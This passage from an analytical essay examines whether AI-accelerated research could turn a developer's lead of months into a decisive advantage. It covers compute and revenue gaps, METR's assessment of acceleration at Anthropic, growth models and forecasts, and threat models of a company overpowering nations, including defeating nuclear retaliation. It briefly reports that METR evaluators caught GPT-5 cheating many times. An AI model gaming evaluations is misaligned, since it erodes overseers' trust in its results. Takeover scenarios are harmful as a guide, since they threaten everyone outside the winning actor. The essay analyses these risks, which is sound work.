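Chinese developers are the most likely to face this problem. US companies are building data centers with millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy and China's own chip industry is behind. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about the longer run, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or eventually make better ones.

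Abiri doubts that export controls can preserve a lead, and cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms, which spent more on research and filed more patents. But the study is weak evidence of the size of the compute gap, because AI developers can still have too few chips while chip companies in the same country file more patents.

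### Whether compute decides the order

Compute alone does not determine which model is best. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for five models, and their ranking does not follow the size of their training runs.

| Model | Developer | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
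| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Grok 4 fell short of GPT-5 despite its much larger training run. Alibaba's Qwen3 came within two points of Grok 4 in the same month with about a hundredth of the compute. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 points below GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its compute.

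Qwen3 and gpt-oss used nearly the same compute and came out eleven days apart, but Qwen3 scored five points higher, equivalent to about four months of progress at the frontier. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, choices about data and training methods seem able to move a model's score by several points.

These figures count only the calculations used to train the model itself. They leave out earlier experiments and any benefit from training on a stronger model's answers. A company with a large overall budget can therefore produce an efficient model with a modest training run, and a company that copies a stronger model well can look more efficient than it is. Epoch AI also suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

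A company's total spending predicts its place on the index better than the size of any one training run does. All the companies that led the index up to the summer of 2026 are compute-rich, and those with about a tenth of the leaders' compute have trailed by some months. Compute seems to determine which companies can compete for first place, but not which of them gets it.

### Revenue that pays for compute

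The leaders' main advantage is a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI, as You and Bye (2026) describe in *An update on AI's most important number*. They put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion twelve months before. Anthropic's reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable because, when customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

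Other companies that mainly develop models earn far less. You and Bye put each one's revenue below $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese firms earn this revenue directly from consumer apps, model access, business and government work, and licensing, and indirectly through cloud services and advertising.

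The leaders spend much of their revenue on compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's has risen by about a third each year. OpenAI probably still spends more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, while Anthropic's third-quarter rate is equivalent to about $40 billion a year.

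Even at this scale, compute is hard to get. The news outlet TMTPost reports in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) that Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure, up from 48% in the second quarter. About half of that spending went on short-term commitments, which cost much more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, planned to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that this was too little to meet demand. A company with a billion dollars in revenue cannot outbid Anthropic when chips are scarce.

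Developing a model also has strong economies of scale, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. Research and training cost the same however many people use the finished model, and only the cost of running it rises with use. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Its revenue was $4.5 billion, so research and training compute alone cost 91 cents for every dollar it earned. A company with $1 billion in revenue would have had to spend more than four dollars for every dollar it earned to match Anthropic's spending on that compute.

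Small developers also spend heavily on compute. It made up more than half of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and all three spent two to three times what they earned, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Anthropic expected to become profitable by 2028, while the two Chinese companies did not expect to in the foreseeable future.

Revenue doesn't yet cover the leaders' plans either. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but those costs were smaller than the company's revenue, so other expenses must account for most of the loss. Planned data centers cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*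 (2026) describes these sums as well beyond the leading developers' profits and perhaps beyond what they can raise on their own. Epoch AI still thinks a shortage of money is unlikely to stop their growth in the near future. The loop therefore depends on investors and business partners who expect much higher revenue later.

### A small group whose members change places

Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89% of the revenue in a group of 34 leading AI startups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. The figure overstates the two companies' share of the whole market because it leaves out Google, which isn't a startup.

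Within this pair, the order has reversed. Anthropic had about $9 billion of their combined $30 billion in annual revenue at the start of 2026, or 30%. By August it had about $65 billion of $105 billion, or 62%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal companies. For Anthropic and OpenAI as a market of two:

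- At the start of 2026: 0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58
- In August 2026: 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53

Concentration hardly changed, although a different company was now ahead. A customer who wanted a third supplier of similar size would have been no better off.

The formula for compute gaps helps explain how companies can change order while the group stays the same. OpenAI's budget of $50 billion is a quarter larger than Anthropic's rate of about $40 billion. If costs fall 16-fold a year, that difference is worth about one month, so a good research idea or an earlier release date can easily outweigh it. A company with a tenth of the compute is ten months behind and would need much more luck to catch up.

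The leaders also bet on different capabilities. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI and Google competed for the best reasoning scores while Anthropic concentrated on software engineering and made Claude the default choice for programmers. That bet succeeded when AI agents began to write a large share of companies' code. SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which one developer pulls ahead with an advance, and the others work out how it was done and catch up. Open models took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but less than five to match Claude Opus 4.5, whose release SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the era of agents.

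A lead in revenue can outlast a lead in capability. SemiAnalysis found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on its own set of benchmarks, but its staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around its models. Customers who have built a model into their own products also face costs if they switch.

In an oligopoly, each company limits what the others can do, because customers and employees can leave for a rival of similar strength. No company has a decisive strategic advantage while that remains true. But a few companies can still hold a great deal of power between them, and that power doesn't spread more widely when a different company takes the lead.

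The most secure members of the group may be the cloud providers rather than the model developers. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI must give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the AI Now Institute considers Amazon, Microsoft and Google best placed to win the AI race, because every developer that needs more compute becomes their customer.

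### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four ways the AI market could develop, depending on how interchangeable models become (commoditization) and how much capital a company needs to build a competitive model.

| | A competitive model needs little capital | A competitive model needs a lot of capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | *Generic AI*: many companies reach the frontier and models become cheap, like medicines after their patents expire. Companies that build applications gain most. | *Brent Crude AI*: models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only a few very large companies can afford to produce them. Owners of infrastructure gain most. |
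| **Models differ in important ways** | *Specialized Frontiers*: general models are much alike, but companies with special data lead in particular fields. | *Big AI*: each generation needs more compute, data and money than the last, and a few giants share the profits. |

Gahntz thinks the outcome is open and sees a risk of excessive concentration in all four cases, though in different parts of the industry. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in each. Only the Big AI case would justify the very high valuations of today's leading developers.

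In late 2026 the market lies somewhere between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Capital requirements are plainly high, but it is harder to say how interchangeable models are. By August, Fireworks alone, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. Many customers evidently find open models good enough. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have kept growing very fast while charging more than their open competitors, which would be difficult if customers saw no difference.

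None of the four outcomes is permanent dominance by a single company. Even in Big AI, the scenario most favorable to the leading developers, they earn the profits of an oligopoly. A single winner would require a further change, such as AI that speeds up its developer's own research or a financial collapse that removes most competitors.

### What a financial bust could do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI crash like those of the railroad era could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroad industry consolidated after the panic of 1873. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, recounts that seven groups of financiers controlled two-thirds of US railroad mileage by the early 1900s. Electricity companies merged into regional monopolies after Samuel Insull's utility empire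 failed in 1932, and large telecom companies bought up bankrupt competitors after the crash of the early 2000s.

The tracks, power plants and fiber-optic cables left from those earlier busts worked for decades, and farmers, manufacturers and internet startups profited from them whoever the new owners were. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, expects AI to be different because its chips are useful for only one to three years. A newcomer could not build a strong competitor from a bankrupt company's old chips. Only companies with large, steady profits from other businesses could keep buying new ones, and Kshirsagar names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

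OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list, so the companies with the best models today could be among those that a bust forces to sell. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic has commitments of more than $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages more than $100 billion a year, and Anthropic earned $17 billion in its latest quarter. Much of its revenue depends on how heavily customers use its models and is not under long-term contract, so it could fall quickly while the bills stayed the same. Google would be in an especially strong position because it has its own frontier models, chips, data centers and profits.

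Kshirsagar's argument may be too pessimistic about old hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less, as summarized in its *Open-weight models*. Two-year-old data center chips should therefore still run very capable models, even if they couldn't train the best one. A bust would also cut the leaders' spending, and followers gain ground when the leaders' compute stops growing.

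Open-weight models would survive a crash better than chips, since a file of parameters does not wear out. Kshirsagar sees them as the main way the benefits of AI could still spread after a bust, and wants governments to support them with public access to compute and rules that make it easier to switch between systems. But new open-weight models would be harder to get if the companies that now pay to train them failed.

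## How faster AI research could turn a lead of months into a large gap

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies' leads lasted weeks or months, but the capability gap created by a lead depends on how fast AI improves. If AI systems take over more of AI research and speed it up, a company with the same three-month lead that earlier leaders had could end up with far stronger models than its closest rival. This is the main reason to doubt that past leads are a good guide to the effects of future ones.

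### The same delay at a faster pace

Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t, and suppose a follower takes the same path L months later. Then:

gap in capability = C(t) − C(t − L)

The capability gap between the leading developer and a rival some months behind is the progress the leader made in those months. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead amounts to about 3.5 points. At twice that pace, the same lead would amount to 7 points, a larger margin than GPT-4 had over its closest rival in 2023.

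In June 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, applied this reasoning to companies in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other, but sees a good chance that a company holding such a lead around the time AI matches human AI researchers would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' AI. How likely this is depends heavily on how fast AI improves from then on.

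Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. At that speed, a rival three months behind would be missing progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace.

### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose a company's software efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of computation, has been doubling every six months. AI then begins to speed up its research. The next doubling still takes six months, but each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before. A follower goes through the same stages three months later. The numbers are only illustrative.

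| Doublings since the speed-up began | Months since it began | Length of the latest doubling | Leader's advantage in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 17.7 | 3.1 months | 2 times |
| 8 | 25.0 | 1.3 months | about 4 times |
| 12 | 27.9 | 0.5 months | about 16 times |

At the start, the follower could make up for its worse software with 40% more chips. After twelve doublings it would need sixteen times as many chips as the leader, though still only three months behind. The leader's advantage grows from 1.4 times to 2 times in the first year and a half, which outsiders might not notice, and from 4 times to 16 times in the last three months.

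The doubling times in this example never add up to more than 30 months, however many doublings there are. The example therefore implies infinite efficiency after 30 months, so something has to stop the acceleration before then. If both companies run into the same limit, the follower reaches it three months after the leader and the gap closes again, unless the leader has used its large advantage to stop the follower.

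### When the feedback speeds up and when it fades

Whether the doublings get shorter depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find. A standard growth equation combines them:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

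For A to keep growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort therefore supports r doublings of software efficiency, where:

r = λ ÷ β

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as much AI labor, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the gap between leader and follower shrinks.

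The value of r is very uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes values above 1, at which the feedback accelerates, and values below 1, at which it fades.

The result is sensitive to the exact value of r. If λ is 1, the example in the table corresponds to an r of about 1.5. With an r of 1.2, each doubling would take only 11% less time than the one before, and the leader's advantage after twelve doublings would be a little over 3 instead of 16.

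### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from a single company, Anthropic. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other compensation.

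METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Considering all its evidence, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

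METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported early signs of it doing so.

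Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The assessment also covers only tasks with clear right answers, and Anthropic's benchmarks are getting too easy to distinguish between its best models.

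Data on Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the explanation that the company made a single jump with Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data on public models alone would leave that explanation open. A jump combined with a faster pace is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the discussion site LessWrong, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A one-time jump from a larger model doesn't support the argument about growing gaps, which depends on a slope that keeps getting steeper.

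METR's result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who did not work on METR's assessment, explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

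Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If compute grows as before, software has to provide all the extra speed. Let s be the share of progress that compute normally supplies, and let m be the factor by which overall progress speeds up. Software progress must then speed up by:

(m − s) ÷ (1 − s)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and that better training algorithms and improvements made after the initial training each add a further threefold gain. Compute accounts for about 41% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to be 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace, which is within Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

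Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labor does not speed up research in proportion. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling the speed of software progress, the range Cotra uses, would then require 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

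These staff reports add little support. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR's own calculation from July 2026 gives a lower figure. Starting from an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce, and assuming that coding had taken half their time, METR (2026) calculated:

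8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The calculation covers only help with coding and assumes the extra code is as good as the old. With the same shares for compute and software as above, 2.8 times the labor would multiply the overall pace by about 1.4. The difference between that figure and Cotra's is large because small changes in the measured pace imply big changes in researchers' productivity.

### Other measurements

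In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, and lower is better. All the models were tested on the same unseen part of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in five years at the old rate.

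Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that capability improves seven times faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the training stage that loss measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in December, names the same limitation. Broader capability indexes also show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

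OpenAI's break may also have had little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. A model that OpenAI's president described as the result of two years of research arrived around March 2026, close to the break. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research all at once, and the fast decline in loss would end when the backlog ran out.

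**Research taste.** *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI models can choose good experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so better coding cannot raise the score. Each run ends after 40 hours of computation on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

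Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less experimental compute than the best experts to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since, while the scores they eventually reach have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The test gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't measure whether AI can pick problems worth solving.

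**Use of coding agents.** Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured an input to research by valuing OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. A monthly doubling would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year, and nobody thinks research output has grown nearly that fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures because research has many other bottlenecks.

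### Acceleration at one company or at all of them

The gap grows fastest if only the leader speeds up. If every developer speeds up, the formula still gives a larger gap for the same delay, but the followers have a better chance of shortening it.

METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it added models from developers other than Anthropic. METR says Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

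The public frontier does not show a second acceleration. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points in autumn 2026, 16 more than GPT-5 had scored a little over a year before. That is close to the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. Anthropic's internal trend is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. The two scales are not quite the same, but they are similar enough for the gap between the two rates to matter.

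The blogger nostalgebraist proposed an explanation that fits both trends in a comment written after METR's assessment. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it became the leader. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and it caught up and then took the lead. Each company sped up once, so the frontier as a whole has not become four times as fast. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

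METR also thinks that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration, but it attributes most of the continued acceleration to AI. It bases this on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. METR's staff saw data that nostalgebraist did not, which is a good reason to give their conclusion more weight, but a conclusion from one investigation of one company could easily be wrong.

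So far, the acceleration at Anthropic has mostly helped it catch up. The next year would be a better test of whether it can open a large gap. If Anthropic kept improving by 29 points a year while its rivals improved by 14, it would gain 15 points on them in twelve months, three times GPT-4's margin in 2023. If the leading companies' scores instead stay within a few points of each other, either the others have sped up too or Anthropic has slowed down.

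### Limits on compute and experiments

The growth model above assumed that research needs only AI labor. But research also needs chips to run experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. If labor and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times as much labor with the same compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it only ten times as fast.

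This also makes a self-accelerating feedback loop harder to achieve. With a fixed number of chips, only the labor half of research effort would grow with A, so the growth rate would rise only if λ ÷ 2 were larger than β, meaning r would have to be above 2. If the estimate of 1.2 describes the return on labor and compute growing together, software improvements alone would not be enough. Research could still go much faster than before, but sustaining that speed would require growth in compute.

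This limit is weaker than it would be if compute were fixed, because the leading companies' compute has been growing several-fold a year. Choosing better experiments also weakens it, since researchers then need fewer of them. The TasteVal result was 2.3 times less compute for the same score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

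Once AI labor is cheap, research speed also depends more on how many chips a company has to run AI researchers and test their ideas. A company with better software but far fewer chips would gain less from automation. Automation therefore favors the few companies with the largest budgets and could help one of them overtake a leader that has less compute.

### Copying and rivals who speed up too

The formula treats the delay L as fixed, but the delay may shrink as progress speeds up. In the example, the follower's disadvantage would still be 1.4 times after twelve doublings only if its delay had fallen from three months to about eight days.

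Some parts of the delay could shrink that much. Capable AI systems could help a follower work out how a rival's model works, or write the code to reproduce it. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence suggests that it, too, thinks its knowledge would help rivals a good deal. Other parts are harder to shorten. A final training run currently takes months, and chips and power stations take longer to build, so a delay of eight days is hard to imagine unless AI also shortens training.

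Rivals can also use AI to speed up their own research, but how much it helps depends on whose AI they use. A company that has to rely on its own weaker models gets less help than the leader and falls further behind. If the leader sells its best model and allows rivals to use it for research, they get the same help as the leader. With equal resources and equally difficult problems, both sides would then improve at the same rate, and a 1.4-times advantage would stay at 1.4 times. The follower might even narrow the gap, because the improvements it still has to make are easier and somebody has already found them.

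Evidence from OpenAI suggests that more than one company is speeding up. OpenAI has given its researchers agents that carry out well-defined, multi-day tasks under human direction, and it reports that this has made their work faster. A gap like the one in the example is most plausible if a leader keeps its best research model to itself, has at least as much compute as its rivals and prevents its methods from leaking. Each condition is possible, but all three would have to hold long enough for many doublings.

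### How much GPT-5 sped up research

GPT-5 came too early to speed up AI research this much. Before its release, METR evaluated it for catastrophic risks and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that evaluators also caught the model cheating many times. Thirteen months later, OpenAI described its agents as handling tasks that would take a researcher a few days.

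In METR's survey of AI users, respondents said that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR 2026). A smooth path between those figures gives a rough estimate of about 1.5 times for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. This estimate is probably too high, because METR gives reasons to doubt such high answers, and its controlled trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced software developers down (METR 2026). Later tools did speed developers up, but METR's trials probably underestimate by how much, because developers left out tasks on which they expected the most help (METR 2026).

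Under the same assumptions, AI researchers who were 1.5 times as productive would improve software 1.2 times as fast and raise the overall pace by about 13%. A three-month lead would then be worth 4 points on the index instead of 3.5. That half-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in any single score, and it includes the help from every AI tool in use at the time. GPT-5 was only a few points better than o3, which researchers already had.

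Extrapolating TasteVal's trend backward from Claude Opus 5.5 also suggests that the best models of August 2025 were only about a quarter as efficient as the best human experts at choosing experiments. The breaks in the data all come after GPT-5's release: October 2025 in Anthropic's scores, December 2025 in TasteVal and February 2026 in OpenAI's loss. Even if AI caused these breaks, GPT-5 gave OpenAI no research advantage that could have kept rivals from passing it three months later.

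### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow its development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

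The main evidence for these forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so they share the weaknesses of that estimate. If Anthropic's acceleration is largely a late effect of reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, the case for such short timelines is much weaker. Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, but also calls the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year naive.

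The companies' own plans point to similar dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

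If AI research becomes largely automated in 2027 or 2028, it will matter a great deal which developer is ahead at that point. The leading developer has changed so often recently that a minor difference in timing, such as the date a training run finished, could determine who gains a very large lead.

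## What a lead must be able to do before it is decisive

A company that automated its research before anyone else might gain a larger lead in capability than any developer has had so far. To impose its will on rivals, it would still have to turn better software and designs into weapons, wealth or control over institutions. Much of that work happens in factories, armies and government offices, where a better model does not always speed things up.

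A lead is decisive only if it lets its owner prevail over even the strongest opponents. A company would face its own government first. A company has no army, so it would have to work through a state or overpower one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the US government may buy powerful AI from companies or become more closely tied to them, and the Defense Department has already awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Most writing on the military route is therefore about states.

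### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects a military lead based on superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defense, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to world domination because a country can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. James Fearon, a political scientist, gives the example of North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection edited by Jim Mitre and others. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares wars between major powers before nuclear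 weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can win.

To escape this situation, a leader would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined this possibility in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) and described three ways to do it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. The table shows what each would take, with the first split into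 its two hardest targets.

| Target | How AI might help | What the attacker still has to do | How the defender can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite radar data to pick out faint traces | Place sensors and underwater drones across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, partly in hostile waters | Jam signals, play recordings of submarines as decoys, patrol in protected waters |
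| Missile launchers on trucks | Search images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts | Track every launcher deep inside enemy territory and hit them all within minutes or hours | Cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, drive faster, disable satellites |
| Command networks | Find and exploit flaws in software | Enter secret, heavily defended networks and stay there undetected | Run several separate networks, disconnect systems, use deep bunkers |
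| Missiles in flight | Predict trajectories and distinguish warheads from decoys | Build and deploy enough interceptors | Launch more missiles and decoys, or deliver bombs in other ways |

Many of the defender's options are cheap and need no advanced AI. Fearon adds that a country worried about missile defenses could smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's territory, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defenses. Disabling the command network may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

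The attacker also has to succeed against almost every weapon at the same time. Suppose the defender has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

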